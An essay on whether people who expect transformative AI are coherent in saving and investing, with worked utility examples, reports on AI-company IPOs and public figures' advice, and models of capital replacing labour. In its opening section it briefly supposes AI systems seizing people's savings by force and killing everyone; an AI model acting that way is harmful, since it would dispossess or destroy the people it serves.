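# Why people who expect transformative AI still accumulate capital, and whether that is coherent

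## What looks contradictory about saving for a world remade by AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for instance by automating most human labour. Many people in technology, finance and AI research expect it within their working lives, and some of them expect it to kill everyone. Many of these people still pay into pensions, buy houses and take part of their pay in shares. Some seek out shares in the companies building the technology. Economists can say something about what wealth would be worth after such a change and what can be inferred from market prices about investors' beliefs. Philosophers of rational choice study what a person with given beliefs ought to do. Both fields are needed to judge whether these people's behaviour is consistent with their expectations.

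Call the period in which transformative AI arrives and spreads the transition. The charge of incoherence then runs like this:

1. Transformative AI will probably arrive within the saver's horizon, that is, before the saver means to spend the savings.
2. After the transition people will be dead, or dispossessed, or so rich that savings add nothing to their lives.
3. Savings are worth only what they later buy.
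4. So saving is pointless.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, which leads people who expect extinction and people who expect abundance to the same conclusion about their pensions. After extinction, no savers or heirs are left to spend the money. In an expropriation, a state, a faction or AI systems take the savings by force, law or taxation, though the savers may badly need them. With abundance, people still own their savings but hardly notice them.

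In the optimistic scenario, AI makes everyone as rich as a millionaire, whether or not they saved. Marginal utility, the benefit a person gets from one more unit of spending, falls as the person gets richer, so an extra thousand dollars matters a good deal to a student and very little to a millionaire. If the scenario comes true, people who saved will have put off spending that would have benefited them more at the time. Economists describe households as smoothing consumption, which means saving or borrowing to move spending from times when it adds little to times when it adds more. Workers save for retirement because they expect their income to drop. By the same reasoning, workers who expect their income to soar should spend now and perhaps borrow.

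Forecasters disagree about how soon a saver should expect transformative AI. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Patel (2026) reported in late November that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives more than a 50 percent chance to AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gives about 20 percent and has a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He added that people who quote such dates often mean different milestones, from a new capability in a laboratory to a visible effect on the physical world.

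### Money, capital and power

People on both sides of this argument often say "money" when they mean something broader, and much of their disagreement disappears once they define the term.

Money here means banknotes and bank balances. Capital means productive things other than labour, such as factories, data centres and software, and claims on them, such as shares. Power is the ability to decide what other people, organisations or machines do. It can come from votes in a company, public office or command of an army. People can use wealth to gain some power, and can use power to seize wealth, but a person can have a lot of one and little of the other.

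Anthropic's stock market listing shows that capital, money and power can be separated. When the company, which makes the Claude models, listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, each of its seven founders sold about 3.4 million shares, for $1.96 billion in all, according to Huxiu's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026), an account from the Chinese business press. The sale turned capital into money without reducing the founders' power, because a special class of shares gives their joint holding company 50.1 percent of the votes, and Anthropic can issue new shares without lowering that percentage.

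Ownership could still matter even if currency disappeared. If robots make everything, whoever owns the robots has a say in what they make, whether or not anyone counts the output in dollars. Conversely, a government that directs all production might keep a currency in circulation but ignore every shareholder. So "money will be irrelevant" does not imply "capital will be irrelevant". Anyone arguing that saving is pointless needs to show that capital will be irrelevant, because most long-term savers hold much of their wealth in shares, property and pension funds.

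### What coherence asks of a person

People act coherently when their actions fit their own probabilities and values, whether or not those are correct. Someone who is certain that the world will end in March and spends everything by February is acting coherently, though the belief is very likely wrong. An action is incoherent if, given the person's own probabilities and values, another available action would have been better.

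This means the charge of incoherence has to be made against individuals. In a community where some members announce the end of money while others buy index funds, every member may be acting sensibly on their own forecast. Someone who exaggerates a forecast in public and saves according to a milder private one is not being candid, but their saving is coherent. Coherence depends on values as much as beliefs. Someone who expects no personal benefit from wealth after the transition may still want it beforehand, to give away, to influence how the transition goes, or to feel secure. But a person who is nearly certain of all three premises, cares only about later consumption, and still skips holidays to fund a pension has made a mistake.

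### What believers have said

The best-known statement comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. For years the company warned investors on its website that they could lose everything and would be wise to treat an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it was "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. heise online's *Investments are donations* found the reason odd because OpenAI was warning that it could not tell what a return would be worth if it succeeded, rather than that it might fail. NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?* reported that the warning was still in use in 2025, around the time the Japanese investor SoftBank led a funding round that valued the company at $300 billion.

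The warning is no longer on OpenAI's website. *Our structure*, the page that describes the company's arrangement since its restructuring on 28 October 2025, omits it and says that all holders now own "the same type of traditional stock", which grows in value with the company. The restructuring also removed the old caps on investors' profits, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. It is harder to establish whether the warning remains in the company's legal papers, because OpenAI submitted its draft prospectus confidentially to the American securities regulator, as InvestmentNews' *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* (2026) reported in June.

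This episode is weaker evidence of incoherence than critics have claimed. The original warning expressed doubt about the role of money, which is as much a reason to hold some money as to hold none. Its deletion does not prove a change of mind, because the warning concerned shares in OpenAI Global, LLC, whose terms no longer apply. A company that sells shares to pay for data centres is also spending the money rather than saving it. If anyone acted incoherently, it could only be the investors who believed the warning.

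Anthropic's share sale raises the same puzzle with higher stakes. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned buyers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share the worry. It also reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. The risk factors fill over 90 pages, about a third of the document, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). A few weeks earlier, one Anthropic employee had publicly put the odds of extinction above 10 percent, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. Investors bought $81.3 billion of the shares anyway. Prospectuses list remote dangers for legal protection, so this one is weak evidence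 of what the company's leaders believe, and Amodei's estimate is better evidence. But even by his estimate, the most likely outcome is that humanity survives and there are still living shareholders.

On a podcast in January 2026, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, advised listeners not to bother "squirreling money away" for a retirement 10 or 20 years off (Fortune, 2026). HousingWire printed a fuller version, in which Musk said that saving for retirement will be irrelevant if any of the forecasts from that conversation come true. Listeners who took the advice as unconditional missed that it depends on how likely they think those forecasts are.

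In June, on the eve of the SpaceX share listing that made him the world's first trillionaire, Musk gave his reasoning in more detail, as reported in *Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant' in the future* (Rogelberg, 2026). He argued that robots will produce so much that the supply of goods will outrun the supply of money, prices will fall, and eventually nobody will need currency. This doesn't show that saving is pointless, because each saved dollar buys more when prices fall. Musk's further claim that AI and robots will "run out of things to do for humans" would make saving pointless if true, but that is the abundance case again and doesn't depend on a theory of money.

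The podcast's host, Peter Diamandis, asked whether money was really losing its value just as Musk was becoming a multi-trillionaire. "Yeah, pretty much," Musk replied, explaining that his fortune was a percentage of some companies and was not "sitting in the bank account". This distinction between money and capital removes one contradiction, but it doesn't explain why he would want the shares, since dividends would be as useless as cash in a world where robots have run out of things to do for people. He might want them to control what the companies do, which would be a coherent reason, but he didn't give it in that exchange.

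Nate Soares reaches the same practical conclusion from the opposite forecast. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in The Atlantic, reports that he does not put money into a 401(k), the usual American workplace pension, because he does not expect the world to be around when it pays out. His conduct matches his belief, but a person can skip a pension and still keep savings in an ordinary account, where they are easier to reach, so his case is limited evidence about saving in general.

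Allison Schrager, a Bloomberg columnist, replied to Musk in February 2026 that people save and invest to hedge against a future that nobody, including Musk, knows. She added that they would need to save even if the best future came about. A commenter in the online discussion *Rational retirement plans* argued that short timelines are a reason to save less for retirement, but probably not to save nothing, because it would be unpleasant to reach old age without savings if the world turned out ordinary.

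### What believers do with their own wealth

How the staff of AI companies invest should be better evidence than what people say, since many of them have both strong views about AI and a great deal to invest. The figures on their holdings are reliable. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) summarises company filings showing that Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion stock options and over 1.1 billion other share awards. At the offer price of $83 a share, the total came to nearly $250 billion. For a workforce of roughly 5,300, that fits the average of over $40 million each reported in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026).

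The holdings reveal very little about beliefs. Employees received the shares as pay and mostly could not yet sell them. According to Huxiu, eligible staff could sell at most 10 percent on the first day, and most ordinary employees must sell through plans they fix in advance, which start only after a 60-day wait. An employee's holdings would have looked the same in November 2026 whether they thought the shares would be worthless by 2030 or would buy a galaxy.

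The evidence about what staff want to do with their shares is anecdotal. Wealth advisers told reporters that many Anthropic employees say they have great confidence in the company but want cash as soon as they can get it, because they fear swings in the share price. That fear was reasonable, since the shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and fell below the offer price within three trading days. At OpenAI, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, an average of around $11 million each. An employee whose salary and savings both depend on one company has an ordinary reason to sell some shares whatever AI does next, so such sales need not mean a loss of faith. Employees who move the proceeds into other investments are also still saving.

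Someone who believed saving was pointless would sell and then spend the proceeds, but the reports mostly suggest otherwise. The luxury that one former OpenAI employee heard about most often from colleagues who had cashed out was an espresso machine. *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Anthropic staff talk to their advisers about family homes, furniture and help for relatives. Long hours may explain the thrift just as well as any theory of the future. A house is also ambiguous evidence, because it is both something to enjoy now and an asset to keep.

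All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their equity, and about half the staff take part in a scheme in which the company matches gifts of shares. People who hold shares in order to give them away do not need them to improve their own lives after the transition. The founders sold a little over 1 percent of their combined fortune at the listing, based on the $166 billion figure given by Kanchwala's newspaper.

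No public survey appears to have asked the same people for both their forecasts about AI and their savings rates. The Federal Reserve figures that Fortune set beside Musk's advice cover Americans in general and aren't broken down by what people expect of AI. So nobody knows whether people who expect AI to transform the economy save less than similar people who expect nothing unusual. The puzzle rests on a few public figures, some advisers' impressions, and the large holdings of people who talk about the end of the economy as we know it.

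### Where a saver can resist the argument

Someone who expects transformative AI can defend saving by denying that the technology is likely to arrive before the savings are needed. Or they can accept that timing but deny that death, dispossession and satiety are the only possible outcomes, since perhaps people will survive, keep their property and still want some things that are scarce. Anyone who values the security or influence that wealth gives before the transition is over can also deny that savings are worth only what they later buy. Finally, someone could accept that each premise is probably true and still reject the conclusion, arguing that a saver must also provide for futures in which one of them is false.

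## When saving pays across several possible futures

Few people who expect transformative AI are sure what it will bring. The same person may see some chance of extinction, of abundance, and of growing old in a world much like this one. The standard economic rule for such a person is to keep saving until the last dollar saved is worth as much, averaged over all those futures, as it would be if spent today.

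To value a saved unit in one future, multiply three numbers: the probability of that future, the gross return (what the unit has grown to by then, after inflation, so that 1.5 means a gain of 50 percent) and the saver's marginal utility there. Then add up the results:

marginal utility today = sum over futures of (probability × gross return × marginal utility in that future)

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish use the same condition to infer a whole market's beliefs from interest rates. Extinction adds nothing to the sum, and shared abundance adds little. If those were the only possible futures, it would be nearly right to call saving incoherent.

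But people might also lose their wages and keep their property. Barnett (2025) argues in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that AI that does human work cheaply could push wages below what a person needs to live on. Investments could grow at the same time because the machines are so productive. Savers would then be poor without their savings, so each dollar saved would matter a great deal to them.

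### A worked example

In this example, someone earns 100 today and saves an amount s. They value a later benefit as much as the same benefit now. Their utility is logarithmic, so marginal utility, the benefit of a further unit of spending, is one divided by spending and halves when spending doubles. They expect one of four futures, with numbers invented for illustration.

| Future | Probability | Income | Gross return | Value of the first unit saved |
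|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4 | 100 | 1.5 | 0.006 |
| Wages collapse | 0.3 | 10 | 5 | 0.150 |
| Shared abundance | 0.2 | 1,000 | 5 | 0.001 |
| Extinction | 0.1 | none | none | 0 |

For the wage collapse, the last column is 0.3 × 5 ÷ 10, or 0.15. The whole column adds up to 0.157. A unit spent today is worth 1 ÷ 100, or 0.010, so saving it is worth almost 16 times as much. Over 95 percent of the value of saving comes from the future in which wages collapse.

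As the person saves more, today's spending becomes scarcer and the futures become less needy. The best amount is the one that makes both sides equal:

1/(100 − s) = 0.4 × 1.5/(100 + 1.5s) + 0.3 × 5/(10 + 5s) + 0.2 × 5/(1,000 + 5s)

At s = 30 the left side is 0.0143 and the right side is 0.0144, so the person should save about 30. Someone certain of the ordinary future solves 1/(100 − s) = 1.5/(100 + 1.5s) and saves about 17. So a person who thinks AI will probably transform the economy, and who sees a one in ten chance of it killing everyone, should save nearly twice as much as someone who expects nothing unusual.

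Changing one assumption can reverse that result. If the 0.3 chance of a wage collapse moves to shared abundance, the first unit saved is worth 0.0085, less than the 0.010 it is worth today, so saving no longer pays. Saving also doesn't pay if the savings are lost when wages collapse, since a return of zero in that future leaves the first unit worth 0.007.

But even a small chance of wage collapse makes saving worthwhile again. At just 0.4 percent, with abundance making up the difference, the first unit is worth saving. At 10 percent, the person saves 17, as much as someone who expects an ordinary future. Having some savings when wages collapse matters more than the return on them. If savings only keep their value in that future, instead of growing fivefold, the person still saves 26. If only a fifth of the money survives, they save 10.

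It is less clear whether ordinary people can buy such protection. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models households that hold publicly traded AI shares partly because the shares pay off when AI displaces their labour. In the model, they cannot buy the restricted shares that belong to AI owners, so their protection is incomplete. Following earlier work by the economist Jones, the paper also treats extinction risk as highest in the futures with enormous growth. A saver who imagines a fivefold return should therefore consider how likely people are to survive in the futures that produce it.

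### How fast the value of money falls

Logarithmic utility is a convenient assumption and may not describe a given saver. Economists measure how quickly marginal utility falls with a coefficient of relative risk aversion. The logarithm corresponds to a coefficient of 1. At 2, doubling a person's spending cuts the benefit of a further unit to a quarter. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) uses the same family of preferences in a fuller model, with many periods and an unknown date for the invention of transformative AI. In the simple example, the best amounts to save are these:

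| Risk aversion | Certain of the ordinary future | All four futures | Wage collapse replaced by abundance | Savings lost when wages collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 59 | 33 | 0 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 17 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

More cautious people save less here because money grows fivefold in the wage collapse, so a modest sum already covers the worst case and they see little point in adding to it. But their saving rises more relative to what they would save in an ordinary world. At a coefficient of 3, people facing the four futures save more than three times as much as they otherwise would.

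The row for 0.5 describes someone who still wants a good deal more after becoming rich. That person saves 33 even with no risk of a wage collapse. The argument that money invested now might one day buy fractions of galaxies assumes something like this appetite, which is probably stronger than most people's. *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, part of the debate over the market-wide version of the rule, argues that new goods have historically slowed the fall in marginal utility as people get richer, but have not stopped it.

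High enough returns could also make saving for the abundant future worthwhile. With logarithmic utility, and before allowing for probability, a unit saved for that future is worth more than a unit spent today if investments grow by a larger multiple than the saver's own income. In the example, income grows tenfold and savings fivefold. If savings had grown more than eightfold, the person would have wanted to save even with the whole probability of wage collapse moved to abundance. The claim that abundance makes saving pointless therefore also depends on an assumption about returns.

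### Whether spending now does more

John-Clark Levin, who has studied the path to superhuman AI since 2010, gives the opposite advice in *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI*: "Take the Italy trip." Levin argues that if AI goes well, the money saved by skipping the trip will improve life in 2040 much less than the trip would improve it now, and if AI goes badly, the traveller may be dead. He concludes that people in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar today than to wait until after 2050.

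A commenter objected that $1,000 saved now might become $1 million by 2040. Levin replied that most people have no investment with an expected return anywhere near that, and that once people have plenty of everything, time limits what they can enjoy, as it already does for billionaires. Both replies are reasonable, but they concern the abundant future. The original advice covers only two outcomes, abundance and death. Levin did later endorse emergency savings, and explained that the advice was aimed at young people saving for a retirement they imagine will look like 2026.

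The Italy trip is also a slightly awkward example because, as *How much money should we be saving for retirement* points out, most of the things people hope to do before they die will become easier and cheaper if AI goes well. The argument for acting now better fits things that nobody will be able to buy later, such as time with grandparents who may not live to benefit from new medicine, which is also on Levin's list.

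A person with unusually good uses for money today should save less. If every unit spent now did twice as much good as the logarithm implies, the person in the example would save 15 instead of 30, which is a large cut but still leaves them with savings. Good uses also run out. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) that living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a day or a month, but not for years, and that even the shortest forecasts are long enough for people to face the consequences.

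Heavy borrowing has the same problem, but worse. As Mowshowitz observed, someone who borrows until 2033 has more to spend only if they don't set money aside to repay the loan. Lenders will want repayment in both the ordinary future and the wage collapse. With logarithmic utility, utility falls without limit as spending approaches zero, so the person in the example would never choose to owe more than the 10 they could earn after wages collapsed.

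A more ambitious version of the argument is that money spent before the transition can change which future arrives, for instance through gifts to safety research. A gift that does so may well be worth more than anything the giver could buy later. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* has a title that sounds like a recommendation to save, but its writer said in the comments that whether people should save for AGI was not really the point of interest. Few people, however, have an opportunity to influence the outcome when they receive their pay. Mowshowitz advises worried readers to keep their finances intact in case someone offers them a chance to have influence later, which is a reason to save until a good use for the money appears.

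### Playing to your outs

In card games, outs are the cards that could still save a losing hand, and a good player who is far behind plays as though one of them will come. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* applied this idea to AI risk in 2022, as advice for people trying to prevent extinction against long odds. Applied to saving, the argument is that nothing a saver does will matter if everyone dies, so the saver should plan as if people will survive.

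This is partly right. Extinction adds nothing to the value of a saved unit, but people enjoy what they spend today in every future, including the one that ends in extinction, so its probability still counts against saving. In the example, someone who ignored extinction and scaled up the other probabilities to sum to 1 would save 33 instead of 30, which is a small mistake. The mistake grows as extinction becomes more likely, because that person would still save 33. If the other futures keep their old proportions, the right amount is 17 when extinction has a 50 percent chance and about 2 when it has a 90 percent chance.

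A commenter in *Rational retirement plans* argued that even if AI kills everyone in 99 percent of worlds, people will experience only the remaining 1 percent and will want something to live on there. This is a mistake because people will also experience the years of going without to save, and will do so in all the worlds.

At even odds of extinction, the figure is 17, the same as for someone certain that life will go on as usual. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance of extinction and also fears losing their wages can therefore sensibly save as much as their neighbours, though pessimists are often accused of hypocrisy for paying into a pension.

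When choosing between investments, people can consider only the futures in which they survive. Both investments pay nothing after extinction, so its probability doesn't affect which one is better. *Hedging and Survival-Weighted Planning*, a 2026 essay by a former employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separates this choice from the decision about how much to save. The essayist and their spouse sold their OpenAI shares in 2025, partly because they thought that if they were alive to enjoy the money in 2040, the shares would probably have become worthless. The essayist accepted that the chance of survival does affect how much to save, since a lower chance favours consuming more now.

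The method can mislead even when it is used only to choose between investments. Commenters on the 2022 essay objected that card players know their outs, the cards that would let them win, while people facing AI do not. They added that anyone who keeps assuming convenient improbabilities ends up planning for a fantasy. A saver might assume survival, then that courts still protect shareholders, then that one favoured company wins. If each assumption has an even chance of holding given the ones before it, the plan depends on an outcome with a one-in-eight chance.

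### Insurance against being wrong

Mowshowitz retells a story about the American think tank RAND, which worked on nuclear strategy in the 1950s and 1960s. In his telling, its employees put no money towards retirement because they doubted they would live to enjoy it. Their estimate may have been reasonable, since a likely disaster can fail to happen, but there was no nuclear war and they reached old age without the money.

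People who recommend saving as insurance against being wrong about AI sometimes count that risk twice. The 0.4 chance of an ordinary future in the example is already the chance that AI disappoints or comes late, so no adjustment is needed if a person's probabilities reflect all their doubts. But people often leave some doubt out, for example by reporting what follows from their favourite argument without allowing for the chance that the argument is bad. They should move some probability back towards the ordinary future before working out how much to save.

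Saving unnecessarily also does less harm than having no savings if wages collapse. If extinction comes, someone who saved 30 instead of nothing gave up 30 percent of today's spending for no benefit. In the abundant future, they have 1,150 to spend instead of 1,000 and barely notice the difference. In the ordinary future, they have 145 instead of 100, having saved somewhat more than they needed to. If wages collapse, they have 160 instead of 10.

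Savers do not know these probabilities and will revise their estimates as AI develops. *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics* (2026) presents a general model, not specific to AI, of households that are unsure how likely the economy is to move from one regime to another and learn as they go. At first, this uncertainty leads them to spend less and save more as a precaution. Later, the wealth they have built up helps them keep their spending steady.

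Waiting to save more until the effects of AI are clearer works only if people still have salaries from which to catch up. *How much money should we be saving for retirement* suggests that young people can start with a low savings rate and reconsider as they learn more. They can still catch up if they learn that AI has stalled, but if wages are collapsing, they will have lost the income they needed to do so.

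Schrager adds that people could be wrong in a less dramatic way. AI could be useful but slow to raise productivity, the data centres might not pay for themselves, and share prices could fall and stay down for years. In the example, cutting the ordinary future's return from 1.5 to 0.7 lowers the best amount to save only from 30 to 27, because most of the reason to save comes from the other futures.

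### Age, heirs and lost jobs

The example's ordinary future keeps income at 100, which might suit a 30-year-old looking ten years ahead. For a 55-year-old worker, the ordinary future includes retirement, so suppose income there falls to 20. A worker certain of that future saves 43, and one who gives some probability to all four futures saves 38. Even if the whole probability of wage collapse moves to abundance, the worker still saves 24, because a 40 percent chance of ordinary retirement is enough reason to save.

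*How much money should we be saving for retirement* suggests a simple rule, which is to estimate the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by retirement and save that percentage of what one would normally save. For the older worker, the rule gives 40 percent of 43, or about 17. The essay says the right figure is probably somewhat higher, which fits the 24 in the version without a wage collapse. With the wage collapse included, the rule gives less than half of the correct 38. The essay makes an exception for people who expect to lose their jobs to automation soon, but if AI can automate most labour, that exception covers a large share of workers.

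Younger people have more years in which the transition could come before they retire, which weakens the ordinary reason to save. But they also have more future wages to lose, so they have more reason to insure against that loss. Medical advances could add another reason to save, since, as Schrager notes, if AI cures cancer, people will live longer and have more years of retirement to pay for.

Having heirs changes the case for saving less than one might expect, because they would die too in an extinction and would be rich without an inheritance in a future of abundance. Heirs matter most if wages collapse, since young people with no property and no wages would be the worst off. An 80-year-old with grandchildren should therefore give that future heavy weight even if it would arrive after their own death, when someone with nobody to provide for could ignore it.

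Much of the value of savings may come before anyone retires or inherits. Financial advisers often suggest an emergency fund of about six months' spending, which suits a world where people who lose a job usually find a similar one. Someone who saves a fifth of their pay for five years can cover fifteen months of their usual spending, ignoring any return. In *Rational retirement plans*, one commenter wanted savings to allow time to think after losing a job to automation, rather than rushing to retrain for work that might disappear the following year. Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* (2025) also includes saving more among its personal preparations. Such savings are useful even if the world eventually becomes so rich that nobody needs them.

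This is a reason to keep some money within reach, and it explains why some people who expect AI soon save but avoid pension accounts. In *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines*, Jeff Kaufman (2024) argues that avoiding these accounts is often a mistake in the United States, where the money is easier to withdraw than it seems. Savers with a Roth 401(k), a workplace pension whose growth is free of tax, can move the money to a personal account and withdraw their contributions without tax or penalty. An employer's matching contribution raises the return in every future where the account pays out. Mowshowitz estimates that emptying a retirement account early costs 10 percent of the money plus tax, and takes about a week. Kaufman also points to two protections that would matter to someone out of work for a long time. Creditors in a bankruptcy cannot take roughly the first $1.5 million, and retirement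 accounts generally don't count against eligibility for means-tested help.

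## Why capital could matter more once machines do the work

Saving against a wage collapse pays best if capital earns more while wages fall. In December 2024 the writer L Rudolf L published a well-known argument for expecting this, and revised it in 2025 with Luke Drago for The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays. It is a reply to people who say that money won't matter after AGI, and it runs roughly as follows:

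1. AI makes capital a general substitute for labour. A firm that needs mental work done can pay for a data centre running software instead of hiring people.
2. Money will therefore buy results that used to depend on finding talented people.
3. Most people's income and bargaining power come from their labour, so both will fall.
4. Talented people who start without capital will lose their usual routes to wealth and influence, such as founding a company.
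5. Governments are unlikely to even out the ownership of capital.
6. So people who hold capital when AI replaces labour will have a lasting advantage.

The second step starts from how hard it is to buy talent with money today. Rich backers often can't judge who is good, good people are rare, and many of the best care more about their work than about an offer. These problems don't apply to software, because anyone who can pay for the compute can copy it and set it to any task. To show that money often fails to buy talent, the original essay cited Jeff Bezos's rocket company Blue Origin, which fell behind SpaceX despite what the essay called much better funding. A commenter disputed the funding claim, and the later version leaves the example out.

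The step is plausible without the example, but it doesn't show that every owner of capital gains an edge. If all investors can hire copies of the same brilliant researcher, their edge depends on how many copies they can afford, which favours large fortunes over ordinary savings. The fifth step relies on *The Great Leveler*, a history which found that large reductions in inequality had come from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. The sixth step also depends on inheritance and on who earns the best returns.

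L Rudolf L later added a note saying that the essay's main concern was society's incentive to care about people. States have had selfish reasons to educate their citizens and give them some freedom, because skilled workers make a state richer and stronger, and because workers can strike. Once machines supply the revenue and the military power, a government could still pay everyone a generous income, but it would do so out of benevolence. This is a problem for savers too, because a government that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to respect their property.

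### How easily machines replace people

The first step is a claim about the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, written σ. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, σ is 2. If they use only 5 percent more, σ is 0.5.

A standard formula gives output Y from capital K and labour L when this elasticity is constant, with a as the weight on capital:

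Y = [a × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If capital and labour each earn what their last unit adds to output, their incomes stand in this ratio:

capital income ÷ labour income = a/(1−a) × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

If the capital share starts at 40 percent, the ratio of capital income to labor income is 0.67. Suppose capital per worker then rises a hundredfold. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is one half, so the ratio rises tenfold to 6.7 and the capital share reaches 87 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls a hundredfold and the capital share drops below 1 percent. The table shows the other results as multiples of their starting levels.

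| Elasticity | Capital share | Output per worker | Wage | Return per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 1.7 | 2.7 | 0.0003 |
| 1 | 40% | 6.3 | 6.3 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 87% | 21 | 4.6 | 0.46 |
| Infinite | 98.5% | 41 | 1 | 1 |

Wages don't fall in any of these cases, because in this formula adding more machines of the same kind never lowers them. At an elasticity of 2, the labour share drops from 60 to 13 percent, but each worker earns 4.6 times as much as before because output has grown 21-fold. Wages can fall only if the technology itself changes so that machines can do things that only people could do before.

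The return on each unit of capital can also fall while capital's share of income rises. At an elasticity of 2, the return falls by more than half, and owners as a group do well only because they have a hundred times as much capital. Someone who started with one unit and never reinvested would end up receiving less per year than at the start.

### Whether AI changes the elasticity

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor has been below one until now and that AI will push it above one. They are responding to Thomas Piketty, who claimed that the rich get steadily richer by accumulating capital. They think he was wrong about the past because extra tools are of little use without more workers to use them, so as capital accumulated, its return fell and wages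 rose.

There is good evidence that capital has not easily replaced labour in the past. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found this, at least for the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, a smaller share of income tends to go to capital in those with more capital per worker. Inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. And if capital could have sustained growth without more workers, each advance in technology should have permanently raised the growth rate, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

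Estimates based on tools like hammers and looms are a poor guide to machines that can also do the worker's part. Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and capital is abundant. Adding robots would then not require adding workers, so robots would stay useful as they multiplied, and capital's share of income would rise towards 100 percent.

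If AI is only a partial replacement for people, the labour share could rise instead of fall. Suppose machines make nearly everything cheap, but a few important services still need people. Customers would spend a growing part of their budgets on those services, and the people providing them would become very well paid. L Rudolf L's first step therefore requires AI to replace people almost completely.

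### Whether capital can grow without limit

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht objects that it is much easier to show that capital's share of income will rise than that it will reach 100 percent. He points out that people add to the capital stock only while the return, after wear and tear, is at least what they require to postpone spending, perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year. For accumulation to drive labour's share to zero, the return must stay above that threshold however much capital already exists.

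In the worked case, with an elasticity of 2, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates but never drops below 40 percent of its starting level. Suppose capital first earns 15 percent a year, loses 5 percent to wear, and savers want a 3 percent return after wear. They then stop adding capital when the return falls to 8 percent. By that point, there is about 20 times as much capital per worker, the capital share is 75 percent, and wages are 2.4 times their starting level. If machines were productive enough to earn more than 20 percent at the start, the return would never fall to 8 percent, so savers would keep adding capital and the labour share would shrink towards zero.

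So much depends on a number nobody knows. Albrecht is right that Trammell and Patel move quickly from easy substitution to the extreme outcome, skipping the possibility that the capital share settles at 60 or 70 percent. But the case for owning capital doesn't depend on the extreme outcome, because even a capital share of 75 percent would be a huge change for anyone who lives on wages alone.

Albrecht also argues that fast progress undermines itself by making equipment obsolete. If AI chips lose 30 percent of their value each year, owners must earn about 33 percent a year to keep investing. But chips lose value that fast because newer chips do more for the same money. Although this hurts owners of old chips, the same amount of saving buys more processing each year, so total processing power can keep growing. Obsolescence therefore seems to matter more for which assets to hold than for how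 much income goes to capital as a whole.

Fixed resources are a more serious limit. If land or energy runs short, each new factory or data centre will add less than the last, and accumulation will eventually stop. Trammell and Patel accept this, and expect all income to go to the owners of natural resources if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world. They note that only about 5 percent of global income now goes to resource owners, and that there are few signs of resources regaining their former importance. The disagreement is therefore about timing, and may not matter much to someone saving for the next 30 years. Even if land did run short, income would move from the owners of machines to the owners of land, not back to workers.

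### What happens to wages

In the last row of the table, where machines are perfect substitutes for people, workers earn exactly what they earned before, because someone who does the same job as a machine is worth as much as the machine. This casts doubt on Albrecht's claim that perfect substitution would make labour worthless. Whether workers earn a good living still depends on what the machine costs.

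*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models all human work as small tasks, ranked by how much compute a machine needs to perform them. As technology improves, machines can do harder tasks. This automation makes the economy more productive but crowds workers into the tasks that remain. Investors also build more machines, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages depend on whether automation or the building of new machines is faster.

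In the simplest version, machines and people are equally good at any task both can do. If the existing machines can do nine times as much work as the whole labour force, wages drop once more than 90 percent of tasks are automated. There are then too many workers for the remaining tasks, so some have to compete with machines, and that competition brings everyone's pay down to the machines' level. If the machines could do 99 times as much work, wages would not drop until more than 99 percent of tasks were automated.

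This explains how wages could collapse even though capital and labour have complemented each other in the past. The tasks in the model remain complements, but fewer of them need a person.

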